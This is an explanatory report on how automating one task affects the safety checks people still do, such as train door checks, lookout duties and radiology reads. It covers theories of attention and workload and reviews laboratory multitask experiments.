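# When one task is automated: what happens to the safety duties left to people

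## The question and the terms it needs

Automation usually takes over only some of the tasks in a job. A person keeps the rest, which often include safety checks that no machine performs. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long asked how well people supervise such machines and step in when one fails. A different question is whether people do the remaining checks worse, just as well or better once a machine has taken over another part of the job. This question arises for train operators, radiologists, drivers and nurses, and for people who supervise AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and running code) while doing other work.

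### A train operator's job, by hand and under automation

On London Underground's Jubilee line, an operator can drive by hand or use automatic train operation (ATO), which accelerates and brakes the train for signals and station stops. *Fatal accident at Stratford London Underground station* (2025), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes both ways of working. An operator driving by hand controls the speed into the platform and looks ahead to the stopping point, and so looks at the track. Once the train has stopped, the operator opens the doors, watches passengers get on and off, decides when to close the doors and judges whether it is safe to leave. Under ATO, the operator still does all of this platform work and must still look out for people on the line, although the train will stop at its mark whether or not anyone is looking. In *Brian Mitchell*, a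 coroner's report on the passenger who died at Stratford, Irvine (2025) wrote that the railway expects operators to watch the track closely and to brake if they see something on it.

Speed control is the *automated task* in this job, the part that a machine has wholly or partly taken over. The door checks and the lookout are *adjacent duties*, tasks in the same job that no machine performs and the person must still do. ATO also creates a *monitoring duty*, the task of watching the machine for errors in the automated task, such as braking too late.

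The lookout and monitoring duties differ in what the operator might find, but they are easy to confuse because one look through the windscreen can serve both. Monitoring can reveal an error in the automated task, such as a train overshooting its mark. Spotting a person lying on the rails belongs to the lookout duty, because an ATO system that brings the train smoothly to its mark has made no error, even with someone in front of it.

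| Person | Automated task | Monitoring duty | Adjacent duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train operator with ATO | Speed and stopping | Watching for faulty braking | Door checks; lookout for people on the track |
| Endoscopist with a polyp-detection aid | Spotting polyps (partly) | Judging the aid's marks; finding polyps it missed | Noticing other disease; watching the patient |
| Radiologist with a lung-nodule detector | Finding nodules (partly) | Judging the marks; finding nodules it missed | Reporting abnormalities elsewhere in the scan |
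| Engineer with an AI coding agent | Writing and running code | Checking the agent's code and actions | Responding to faults in a live service |

The engineer in the last row is an *overseer*, a person responsible for approving, checking or stopping what an AI agent does.

In endoscopy and radiology, the machine and the person search together, so these fields need a few more terms. A *cue* is a mark or alert from a machine that shows a person where to look, and an *unmarked target* is something the person should find that the machine has not cued. An unmarked target may fall under either kind of duty. Finding a polyp that the aid missed is part of the monitoring duty, while finding inflammation that the aid was never built to detect is part of an adjacent duty. *Satisfaction of search* means missing a second abnormality in an image because one has already been found. *Inattentional blindness*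 is the broader failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else.

### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

The division of work on the Jubilee line fits a pattern that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described for the process industries in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In her account, designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient try to remove the operator from the system by automating whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not think how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together, so the operator can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them. In a process plant, for example, machines may handle normal running and shutdown while people handle start-up and anything abnormal.

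Most of her paper is about two of these duties, monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it. She writes much less about duties like the door check, but two of her remarks are relevant to them. The first is that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. The second, made in a parenthesis, is that people who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they must watch to control it, but may be poor at noticing changes in others. If the second remark is right, the lookout on a train depended on driving in a way that the door check did not, so ATO could weaken the lookout without affecting the door check. Bainbridge reports no measurements for either remark, so they give reason to expect an effect on some adjacent duties but don't show how large it would be.

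In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) objected to dividing a job into a list for people and a list for machines ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the tasks on the human list change too. Inspectors from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) saw something similar in January 2024, when they watched 34 trains arrive at Stratford, the end of the line. Two operators were putting on coats and a third was putting on a backpack before the train had stopped. They were able to do this because automatic train operation (ATO) was controlling the stop.

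### Complacency, skill loss and neglect of other duties

Automation can impair human work in at least three ways, and evidence for one often gets quoted as if it were evidence for another.

*Automation complacency* means checking a machine's work less often than its error rate warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire scale for the tendency, finds broad agreement on three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. The norm matters because someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be dividing their attention sensibly. In control rooms, managers made operators write down the readings of a steady process to keep them watching it, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

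*Skill loss* means getting worse at the automated task through lack of practice. Bainbridge's example is an experienced operator who, after a long spell of only monitoring, takes over by hand and makes the process swing around its target, as a beginner would. Recent evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 endoscopists.

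This report examines the remaining possibility, that people do their adjacent duties worse. In January 2018 a train leaving Notting Hill Gate station in London dragged a passenger caught in its doors. Its operator had not noticed her, though checking for this had always been part of his job. *Automation and mental workload*, a briefing by the accident inspector Mark Young for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), attributes his lapse partly to *underload*, a state in which a job demands so little that alertness and attention fall. Automatic train operation (ATO) did not cause the door to close on her, and the operator's driving skill had no bearing on the accident.

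Complacency causes harm when the machine makes an error, and skill loss causes harm when the machine is off. But people can neglect an adjacent duty even while the machine is working perfectly, so a record of machine failures will not show this neglect.

People who are complacent about an automated task may also do better work on adjacent duties. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People who pay less attention to the machine can therefore give more to the manual tasks. An experiment in which they overlook the machine's errors does not show that they neglected anything else, and they may have missed those errors because they were doing their other work well.

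### What would answer the question

The ideal study would measure how well people perform the same adjacent duty with and without the automation. Let *m*₁ be the share of trapped passengers, unmarked tumours or other critical events that people miss when the machine does the automated task, and *m*₀ the share they miss when they do that task themselves. The effect of automation on the duty is *m*₁ − *m*₀, which is positive if people perform the duty worse with automation and negative if they perform it better. A result near zero means little unless the study was large enough to detect a difference that would matter. Researchers would assign people to the two conditions at random, or have everyone work in both in varied order, and would hold workload, staffing and output constant or at least measure them.

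Output matters because organisations usually automate to increase it. With ATO the Jubilee line can run up to 30 trains an hour at peak times, which manual driving cannot match. Suppose manual driving allowed 20. If operators missed the same share of trapped passengers in both modes, there would be 50% more accidents per hour under ATO because there were more departures. Counting misses per departure corrects for this, but not for differences in crowding. Jubilee line operators normally drive by hand only at weekends, so comparing the two modes on that line would also mean comparing weekday and weekend passengers.

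Staffing raises a similar problem. If a hospital buys software that shortens each reading and then employs fewer radiologists, a decline in how they perform their other duties may be due to the staff cuts rather than the software.

Workload is harder to treat, because automation may affect the duty by changing workload. An experimenter who added chores to the automated condition until both conditions were equally demanding could erase the effect under study. Measuring workload is safer than equalising it. ERA's briefing points out that automation can raise workload as well as lower it, and Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too.

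Few studies come near this design, most often because they score only the automated task. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the images by 44%. These gains do not show what happened to the radiologists' other duties in the time they saved. Pedersen and colleagues had each endoscopist work without the detection aid, then with it, then without it again, but they counted only polyps. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a trial protocol, takes as its main outcome whether a physician identifies any of five listed findings. Broken ribs are not on the list, so this outcome would not reveal whether physicians had begun to overlook them.

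Other studies record failures in an adjacent duty but have no manual baseline, and people also miss things without automation. *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities* notes that radiologists reading lung-screening scans typically concentrate on the lungs and often overlook disease elsewhere in the scan. In 2020, a train operator on the Bakerloo line, where operators drive by hand, hit a fallen passenger at Waterloo without being aware of them.

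Rarity is a further obstacle. RAIB reports that London Underground's risk model gives operators a 58% chance of seeing a person who has fallen onto the Jubilee line track. Suppose the chance were 68% for operators driving by hand. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a researcher would need about 360 falls in each mode to detect the difference. The line had 13 reported falls in the three years to May 2024, so the ATO half of the study alone would take more than eighty years. To get an answer sooner, researchers have to stage the events, and the results may not carry over to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examined 18 experiments on degrees of automation and found only four whose participants were not students. In those four, and in their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators,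 they found little evidence that the degree of automation predicts performance in complex work.

No single method meets all of these demands, so the case has to rest on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Theory can identify which duties are at risk and under what conditions, but not how large the effects are. Laboratory experiments can establish cause because the experimenter alone decides who gets the automation, but they usually involve novices and invented tasks. Studies of radiologists use professionals and images whose contents the researchers know, and driving simulators let researchers stage hazards that might take years to record on real roads. Observers in hospitals see real duties and real patients, but staffing and caseload can change along with the technology, and people may behave differently when watched. That may have happened when RAIB's inspectors repeated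 their platform survey at Stratford and one other terminus in February 2024 and saw no operator putting on a coat or bag. Studies of people who supervise AI agents come closest to the newest form of the problem, if they score the overseer's other work as well as the agent's. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure in detail, but they do not know how many times operators in the same position noticed the danger and stopped. RAIB calls a factor "probable" when it was highly likely and "possible" when significant uncertainty remains, and it rated the effect of ATO on the first operator's attention at Stratford as possible.

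## Theories of why other duties might suffer or benefit

Six theories bear on what happens to the remaining duties when a machine takes over part of a job. Psychologists developed some of them to explain how people divide their attention, and economists developed others to explain output and wages, so applying them to a door check takes some extrapolation. The theories disagree about whether those duties suffer or benefit, but several could be right for different jobs or different people. The conditions under which each theory applies therefore matter as much as its prediction.

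### Freed capacity

People have limited attention, and two tasks done together compete for it. When the tasks need more attention than the person has, at least one suffers. If a machine takes over one task, the person has more attention for the other and should do it better.

Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, adds that attention comes in several pools, so some pairs of tasks compete more than others. Two tasks interfere more if both involve perceiving and thinking rather than one involving action, if both are spatial or both verbal, and if both use the eyes or both the ears. Within vision, he separates focal vision, which recognises objects and reads text, from ambient vision, which takes in the whole visual field and helps a driver stay in lane. His simplified model scores each task from 0 to 2 for difficulty, then adds up to 4 points for the pair's overlap on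 these four dimensions, giving a total from 0 to 8, where higher means more interference. By this scoring, automating a train's speed control should help the operator keep a lookout, which also needs the eyes, more than it helps them listen to the radio.

Wickens tested a version of the model on data from a driving simulator, in which people drove roads of three difficulty levels while doing a side task presented in one of three ways. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the side task harmed drivers' responses to unexpected hazards, though it had only nine conditions to fit. It predicted lane keeping badly, partly because drivers maintained it at the expense of other things.

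That experiment added a task, and taking one away need not have the opposite effect. Wickens's theory predicts how badly performance suffers when people are overloaded, but not when they have attention to spare. A person who could already manage both tasks has little to gain from losing one. The freed attention may also go elsewhere. Wickens considers it an unsolved question what determines how people allocate attention, and observes that outside the laboratory they often allocate it badly, for example by using a phone while driving. A train operator can spend freed attention on the platform or on packing a bag. Some of it will go to the new monitoring duty, which may require visual attention, as the old task did.

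The theory would be hard to defend if a machine took over a task that had competed with the adjacent duty for the same resources, and clearly overloaded people who were told to put that duty first still did it no better.

### Underload

Wickens considers spare capacity ideal because the worker can use it to handle unexpected events. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, doubt that this capacity remains available. Under their *malleable attentional resources theory*, a person's attentional capacity shrinks when automation lowers the demands of a job. An underloaded operator may then be unable to handle an event that a busy one could have handled. Young and Stanton's example is a driver in a fully automated car, who might do worse at any subsidiary task and might also struggle if the automation failed. Performance should therefore be best at moderate demand and worse when demand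 is lower or higher.

Their evidence for shrinkage comes from driving experiments that measured the attention ratio, the number of correct responses on a side task divided by the time the driver spent looking at it. The ratio fell as workload fell, but it doesn't account for the extra time automation can give drivers to look at the side task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver steering by hand looks at the side task for 10 seconds and gets 12 answers right, a ratio of 1.2. With the car steering itself, she looks for 30 seconds and gets 24 right, a ratio of 0.8. Her capacity has shrunk by a third on this measure, yet she gets twice as many answers right. Shrinking capacity harms an adjacent duty only if extra time on that duty doesn't make up for it.

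Other researchers explain poor performance in dull jobs without assuming any change in capacity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reviews *mind-wandering* accounts, in which monotony causes boredom and attention drifts from the task to the person's own thoughts. ERA's briefing on train automation describes something similar at Notting Hill Gate, where repetitive station stops can lead an operator to respond automatically and miss what is different this time. These accounts also predict that a dull job will harm the door check, but they imply that the operator still has the attention needed and that something interesting could draw it back to the task.

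Laboratory work on vigilance (watching for rare events over a long period) supports both sides. The same review cites experiments in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a brain-stimulation study, cites other experiments in which extra demands made performance decline faster, as an overload theory would predict.

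A theory of underload also needs a threshold below which demand is too low. Young (2021, *In search of the redline*) calls the thresholds for overload and underload elusive. Without a threshold set in advance, a researcher can explain a loss by saying that people were underloaded and a gain by saying that they weren't underloaded yet. Young also raises the possibility that the theory, and perhaps underload in general, applies only to automation. That would seriously limit a general theory of attention, but it matters less here because this report is about adjacent duties under automation.

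A fair test would reduce demand in steps while keeping output and the adjacent duty the same. If people got as much from each second of attention when nearly idle as when moderately busy, their capacity would not have shrunk. If they also did not miss more critical events, the broader worry about underload would be wrong for that duty.

### Lost side benefits

Doing a task by hand partly determines what a person looks at and touches. If another check needs the same look or touch, the person makes it with almost no extra effort. Once a machine does the task, that reason to look or touch is gone, and the person makes the check only if they remember to. For example, a person driving a train by hand also keeps a lookout. Similarly, a nurse who takes a pulse at the wrist can feel that the patient's skin is cold, while a nurse who reads the pulse from a monitor has to decide to touch the patient.

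Attention theory allows that automating one task could make people worse at another. Wickens notes that two tasks sometimes help each other instead of competing, for instance when they concern different features of one object. Removing one such task would also remove the help it gives the other.

Controlling a system by hand may also give people useful information. Young and Stanton cite studies going back to 1969 in which people who were actively controlling a system noticed its failures better than people who were only monitoring it. Early researchers attributed this to the feel of the controls, which may have given people a better mental picture of how the system was working. Later researchers preferred explanations based on vigilance, complacency or trust. The failures were in the system that people were controlling, so the studies concern the monitoring duty. They don't show that people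 use information from manual work for a separate check.

This theory differs from the rest by predicting that only some duties will suffer. Underload should weaken both the door check and the lookout, while a lost side benefit should weaken only the lookout. The loss should also appear immediately, even in busy people. Researchers could test most of these predictions with an eye tracker. The theory would fail if people stopped looking at the relevant place after automation but still caught as much there, or if checks that were never made in the same look as the automated task declined just as much.

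### Reduced caution

On this view, people take precautions in proportion to the danger they feel. A machine makes them feel safer, so they relax their precautions, including those the machine does not replace. A train operator, for example, would feel that the automation made the train safer in general and so take less care over the doors.

The idea is better known in road safety as *risk compensation*. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) argued that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and that the additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside the cars. Most later evidence goes against this. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it encouraged careless driving. *Bicycle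 helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

By contrast, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and that their drivers drove more aggressively. Drivers may respond differently to anti-lock brakes than to seat belts because they can feel the brakes working and use them to drive harder, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. Automation is closer to the brakes in this respect, because the operator sees it working at every station.

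Even so, the theory extends to adjacent duties only if people misunderstand the system or let a general feeling of safety spread from one danger to another. A driver who brakes later because the brakes are better is relying on them to do their job, but an operator who neglects the doors because the train stops itself is relying on a system that does not check the doors. The seat belt and helmet studies give little reason to expect such misunderstanding or spread by default. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how safe people feel as well as what they do. If automation made people feel much safer and their adjacent checks stayed the same, the theory would be wrong for those checks.

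### More output

Automation speeds up one step, so more items pass through the job. The time for manual checks stays the same, so each item gets less of it and the person misses a larger share of the faults. There are also more faults to miss. This theory doesn't require a change in anyone's attention or attitude.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any workplace. An inspector has 60 minutes a day for manual checks, and 5% of items are faulty. Spending *t* minutes on a faulty item gives a 1 − e^(−*t*/2) chance of catching the fault, so extra time always helps, but by less and less. With *N* items a day and *T* minutes of checking time in all, the expected number of missed faults is

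0.05 × *N* × e^(−*T*/2*N*).

| Items a day | Total checking time | Time per item | Share of faults missed | Expected misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 min | 3 min | 22% | 0.22 |
| 21 | 60 min | 2.9 min | 24% | 0.25 |
| 60 | 60 min | 1 min | 61% | 1.82 |
| 60 | 180 min | 3 min | 22% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 120 min | 6 min | 5% | 0.05 |

Tripling output from 20 items to 60 raises the expected misses about eightfold, because there are three times as many faulty items and the inspector, with less time for each, is about 2.7 times as likely to miss a fault. Tripling the checking time as well brings the share of faults missed back to 22%, but the inspector still misses three times as many faults a day as before. Getting back to 0.22 misses a day would take about 5.2 minutes per item, or more than five hours of checking a day.

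The result depends on the shape of the curve. If ten seconds is enough for a check and more time doesn't improve it, people can do more checks without missing a larger share, as long as they still have ten seconds for each. The result also depends on how many more items reach the person, which can be far fewer than the machine's speed suggests. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where one operator ran a circuit-board dipping machine, soldered cables by hand and inspected finished motors. A robot took over the soldering. The estimated increase in this stage's capacity was 81% to 99%, but the stage is a small part of the roughly 53 minutes each motor takes to make, so the estimated gain for the whole process was only about 5%. In the illustration, a 5% rise (from 20 items to 21) increases expected misses only from 0.22 to 0.25.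 The operator's inspections caught two badly inserted cables in 324 operations, but that count does not show how many faults the operator missed or whether inspection was better before the robot came.

The machine may also handle only the routine cases and leave the exceptions to people. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that a machine's success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If they do, people will get through even fewer of them in the same time.

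This theory is easier to test than the others because researchers can time the checks. It would be wrong about a workplace where output rose and the time per check fell, but people did not miss a larger share of faults. It would not apply where managers had added checking time to match the output.

### Time moved to the remaining tasks

Economists have a reason to expect the opposite. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe but doesn't make an acceptable dish, and traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

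In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better, which they call the "focus" mechanism. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker has six minutes per item, splits them equally between making it and checking it, and reaches a quality of 1 − e^(−*t*/2) after *t* minutes on a task. Each task scores 0.78, and the overall quality, which is the product of the two scores, is 0.60. If a machine makes the item equally well, the worker can spend all six minutes checking, which raises the check to 0.95 and the overall quality to 0.74. Even if the machine scored only 0.64 at making the item, the overall quality would be no lower than before. The last row of the table above shows the same effect as a fall in missed faults.

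*Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023) gives field evidence that relief from one task can help with another. Supermarket cashiers in Singapore normally scanned the shopping and took payment. At some counters a machine took the payment instead, and the researchers had managers rotate cashiers between the two kinds of counter for 38 days. Across about 152,000 transactions, the 38 cashiers scanned 10.9% faster when they did not have to take payment, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 17%. Slower cashiers gained most. At the ordinary counters, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer over payment. This suggests that effort on one task made the other harder, which also fits the theory of freed capacity.

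The estimate relies on adjustments for differences between cashiers and times of day. Without them, cashiers at the machine-payment counters were slightly slower on average, at 14.0 items a minute against 14.7, a difference Gong and Png attribute to outliers. More importantly for adjacent duties, they measured speed, and a cashier who scans faster may or may not notice more wrong prices. If the store uses the speed to serve more customers, it may create the pressure that the output theory describes.

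*Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation* reports another experiment, which found the opposite effect on speed. People who worked with a robot took longer over their own tasks than people who worked with another person, although the robot teams finished more projects and finished them sooner. The researchers had expected the robot to make people faster. Slower work could mean less effort or more care, and the time alone does not show which.

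For safety checks, the weakest assumption is that freed time goes where it does most good. *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) tested this at a large Latin American bank. In 2018 the bank introduced an app that automated routine transactions such as opening accounts, and it laid nobody off. Output per worker rose by roughly 20%, but account managers used the freed time for more routine business, even though demand for complex products had increased. In the paper's model, workers try to maximise a performance score, which is a weighted sum of their sales in each category. The app made routine sales easier but did not change the weights, so workers made more routine sales. From January 2021 the bank began to judge them mainly on lending to small and medium-sized businesses, and that lending rose. The shift was concentrated in the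 work the bank had chosen to reward, and long-serving staff were slower to make it.

An adjacent safety check often has a weight near zero in such a score, because nobody sees the trapped passenger whom an operator would have missed, and a missed abnormality on a scan may not come to light for years. Workers' preferences also matter. Gans's *But I Like Doing This!* considers workers who voluntarily give extra time to tasks they enjoy, but few people enjoy checking doors. *The Last Human Gate* notes that employers may use the freed hours for more projects or assign them elsewhere, in which case the worker never has the fixed amount of time that the model assumes.

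Some economists also argue that automating one task does not always make the others cheaper. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) presents a model in which automation lowers the cost of the other tasks when workers and employers know much the same things, but can raise it when what they know differs greatly. The model concerns labour costs and does not directly cover missed faults.

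The economists' prediction would be wrong if workers kept their freed time, output stayed the same, and managers counted the check when judging them, but the workers still spent no more time on the check or did it no better. If any of these three conditions were missing, a null result would be weak evidence against the theory, because Gans and Goldfarb describe workers who have spare time and a reason to spend it on the check.

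The table gives each theory's prediction for the share of critical events that people miss in an adjacent duty, compared with when they do the whole job by hand.

| Theory | Person was overloaded; output unchanged | Person already had time to spare; output unchanged | Output rises; checking time fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed capacity | Fewer misses, if attention goes to the duty | Little change | Gain shrinks as new items use up the attention |
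| Underload | Little change, unless demand falls very low | More misses | Less risk of underload, because the person is busier |
| Lost side benefits | More misses, only in checks that shared a look or touch | The same | The same |
| Reduced caution | More misses, if the person feels safer | The same | The same |
| More output | No change | No change | More misses, if the check needs the lost time |
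| Time moved to remaining tasks | Fewer misses, if the check is rewarded | Small gain at most | Little or no gain, because no time is left to move |

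## Laboratory experiments in which people do several tasks at once

In a laboratory, an experimenter can measure how well people do their other tasks with and without one task automated, which is hard to do on a working railway. Each person does several tasks at once on a simulator, and in some sessions a computer takes over one of them. Many of these simulators imitate a cockpit. One task is usually tracking, which means using a joystick to hold a symbol or an aircraft on its mark. Another is watching gauges and pressing a key when one goes out of range. A third might be moving fuel between tanks or finding targets on the ground.

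Researchers usually call the gauge task "system monitoring", which is easy to confuse with the monitoring duty. If the computer does the tracking and the person still watches the gauges, gauge watching is an adjacent duty. If the computer watches the gauges, gauge watching is the automated task, and the person's monitoring duty is to catch the faults the computer misses. Two experiments on the same simulator can therefore measure different duties, even if both report how many gauge faults people caught.

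Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 young adults on tracking, gauge watching and fuel management. The computer took over a different task for each of three groups of six, and a fourth group had no automation. The automation groups completed four cycles of ten minutes by hand, ten with automation and ten by hand again. They tracked more accurately when the computer took over the gauges or the fuel, and they responded to the gauges faster when it took over the tracking or the fuel. They also caught more gauge faults, though this gain narrowly missed the 5% significance level. Fuel management was better on average when the computer did another task, but it varied so much between people that the difference could be chance.

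The gains generally shrank with practice. For example, automating the tracking task helped people watch the gauges at first, but this benefit had disappeared by the later cycles. Accuracy may have had no room left to improve, but response times did, and by then automation no longer shortened them either. This fits the theory of freed capacity, since practised people need less help. It also suggests that someone with years in a job would gain less from automation than a newcomer does in the first two hours.

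The participants also had little supervising to do. The experimenters asked only after some blocks whether people had noticed the automation deviating, so that they would not put much effort into looking for deviations. People reported between 25% and 50% of the deviations, depending on the task. An operator who is responsible for the machine's errors would have less attention left for other tasks.

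### Pilots with an automated weapon

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, gave 12 pilots more supervising to do. The pilots, who averaged 1,183 flying hours, used a single-seat simulator. They steered along a "highway in the sky" drawn on the main display, watched five lights and four gauges at the upper left, and looked for targets on the ground. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

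Hancock automated only the targeting. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon. To stop pilots from ignoring the automated task, Hancock told them that he would ask afterwards how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, and he made the system choose the wrong weapon for the last target. The pilots alternated between three four-minute manual trials and two six-minute automated trials. Half of them used partial automation first. Their manual tracking did not change from the first trial to the last, so neither practice nor tiredness explains the results.

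| Task left to the pilot | Partial automation compared with manual | Full automation compared with manual | Full compared with partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Smaller error | Smaller error | Smaller error |
| Lights and gauges | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | Slower: 3.81 s against 3.28 s |

The size of the tracking gain is uncertain because of an apparent misprint. The paper's results section gives an average error of 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, which would mean that automation made tracking worse. But the next sentence, the abstract, the graph's caption and the discussion all describe an improvement. If the two numbers were swapped, automation reduced tracking error by about 13%.

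Pilots responded to the lights and gauges about half a second later under full automation than under partial automation, but neither time differed reliably from manual performance. The experiment therefore does not show that automating the targeting harmed this duty, though it does suggest that automating more of a task can leave an adjacent duty worse off than automating less of it. Hancock attributes the difference to where the pilots had to look. Under partial automation no weapon could fire without their consent, so they could look away to the gauges. Under full automation a weapon could fire at any time, so they had to watch the centre of the display to see what it did.

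This explanation is plausible, but Hancock does not report where the pilots looked. The instruction to count correct hits also applied only to full automation, so counting may have slowed the pilots. Because they responded to almost every light and gauge fault in every condition, the experiment could not show a difference in misses, which matter more for safety than a half-second delay. The pilots rated their workload about the same in all conditions.

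### Help with diagnosis and guidance

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a control-room experiment in which 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran itself until something failed in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. The students then had to diagnose the fault, order a repair and keep the air safe in the meantime. They also had two small duties to do without automated help. They had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon as soon as it appeared, which happened about twice a minute.

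One group did everything by hand. A second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, a third had an aid that also listed what to do, and a fourth had an aid that carried out the steps once the student agreed. All the students worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, so each aided group could be compared with the manual group and with its own unaided performance.

Students kept the log better as soon as they received the most automated aid. Those with the two less automated aids improved more slowly, and the manual group hardly changed. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the less automated aids left students more to remember, such as which steps a given fault required or how to carry them out. No group became reliably faster or slower at clicking on the icon. Easing the main task therefore helped people with a duty they had to remember, but not with one that an on-screen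 signal prompted them to do.

The experimenters scored the log and the icon only while a student was dealing with a fault, which is when an aid can help most because the student is busy. They did not score any lapses in the quiet spells between faults, when underload would be most likely.

The aided students also showed that people can do badly at a monitoring duty while doing well at an adjacent one. In the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and between 36% and 50% of each aided group accepted it. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 aided students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so most had not skipped their checks to make time for the log. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and Manzey and colleagues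 suspect that many looked without taking in what they saw.

An aid can also help people do another duty better without taking over any task. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, asked 40 pilots to fly curved approaches by hand in a simulator. Half had a display that drew the route as a tunnel through the air, and half had to read headings and altitudes from a separate panel. The tunnel made steering much easier, and pilots strayed from the path by an average of 15 metres with it and 203 metres without it. On the last approach, a storm on the map unexpectedly changed direction. Sixty percent of the pilots with the tunnel said afterwards that they had noticed, compared with 20% of the others. Among the 20 pilots who heard no radio warning, four of the ten with the tunnel noticed and none of the ten without it.

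This event happened only once, unlike a gauge fault that recurs every minute, so the result is closer to real work than most. It also surprised those who feared that such a vivid display would draw pilots' attention away from everything else. But the storm map was in a corner of the same screen as the tunnel, while the other pilots had to look below that screen for their instructions. Those pilots may have missed the storm because they were looking elsewhere, not because they were busier. Iani and Wickens cite earlier work in which tunnel displays made pilots worse at noticing events outside the display.

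### Which task the machine takes

Relief from one task does not help every other task equally. In one robot-control simulator, 60 students had to steer a ground vehicle with a joystick, watch its video feed for threats, and watch a map for icons that appeared, vanished or moved. When the vehicle steered itself, students identified 48% of the map changes, compared with 44% when they steered. Other students steered throughout but heard a sound whenever the map changed, and they identified 64% of the changes with the sound and 44% without it. Neither kind of help made a reliable difference to how many threats the students spotted. Wickens's theory would predict little benefit from automating the steering, which was easy and mainly occupied the hands. But the theory would also predict that students would spot more threats with the sound, because they had less need to look at the map.

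*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which one aid improved performance on two duties and worsened it on a third. Twenty students each played a tank gunner who also controlled a scouting robot and answered spoken questions. As gunners, they had to shoot enemy soldiers and report civilians. In some runs, a vibrating belt indicated the direction of every enemy soldier, sometimes with matching icons on the screen. The belt's signals were always correct, but it gave none for civilians.

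With the belt, the students found more targets when driving the robot by remote control, and they did better on the questions. But they reported only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% without the belt. Each 15-minute run had ten civilians, so they missed nearly two more per run with the belt.

Freed capacity can explain the two gains, because the robot and the questions had competed for attention with the search for soldiers. The loss fits the theory of lost side benefits. A gunner who scans the landscape for soldiers will also come across civilians, but one who waits for the belt to buzz has less reason to scan. The chapter gives a similar interpretation, that students paid less visual attention to the gunner's station when they had the aid.

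### Aids that make mistakes

With a perfect belt, a gunner can stop looking for soldiers. If the belt sometimes misses one, the gunner has to keep looking, which takes attention away from the robot and the questions. If an aid raises false alarms, people may start to ignore it.

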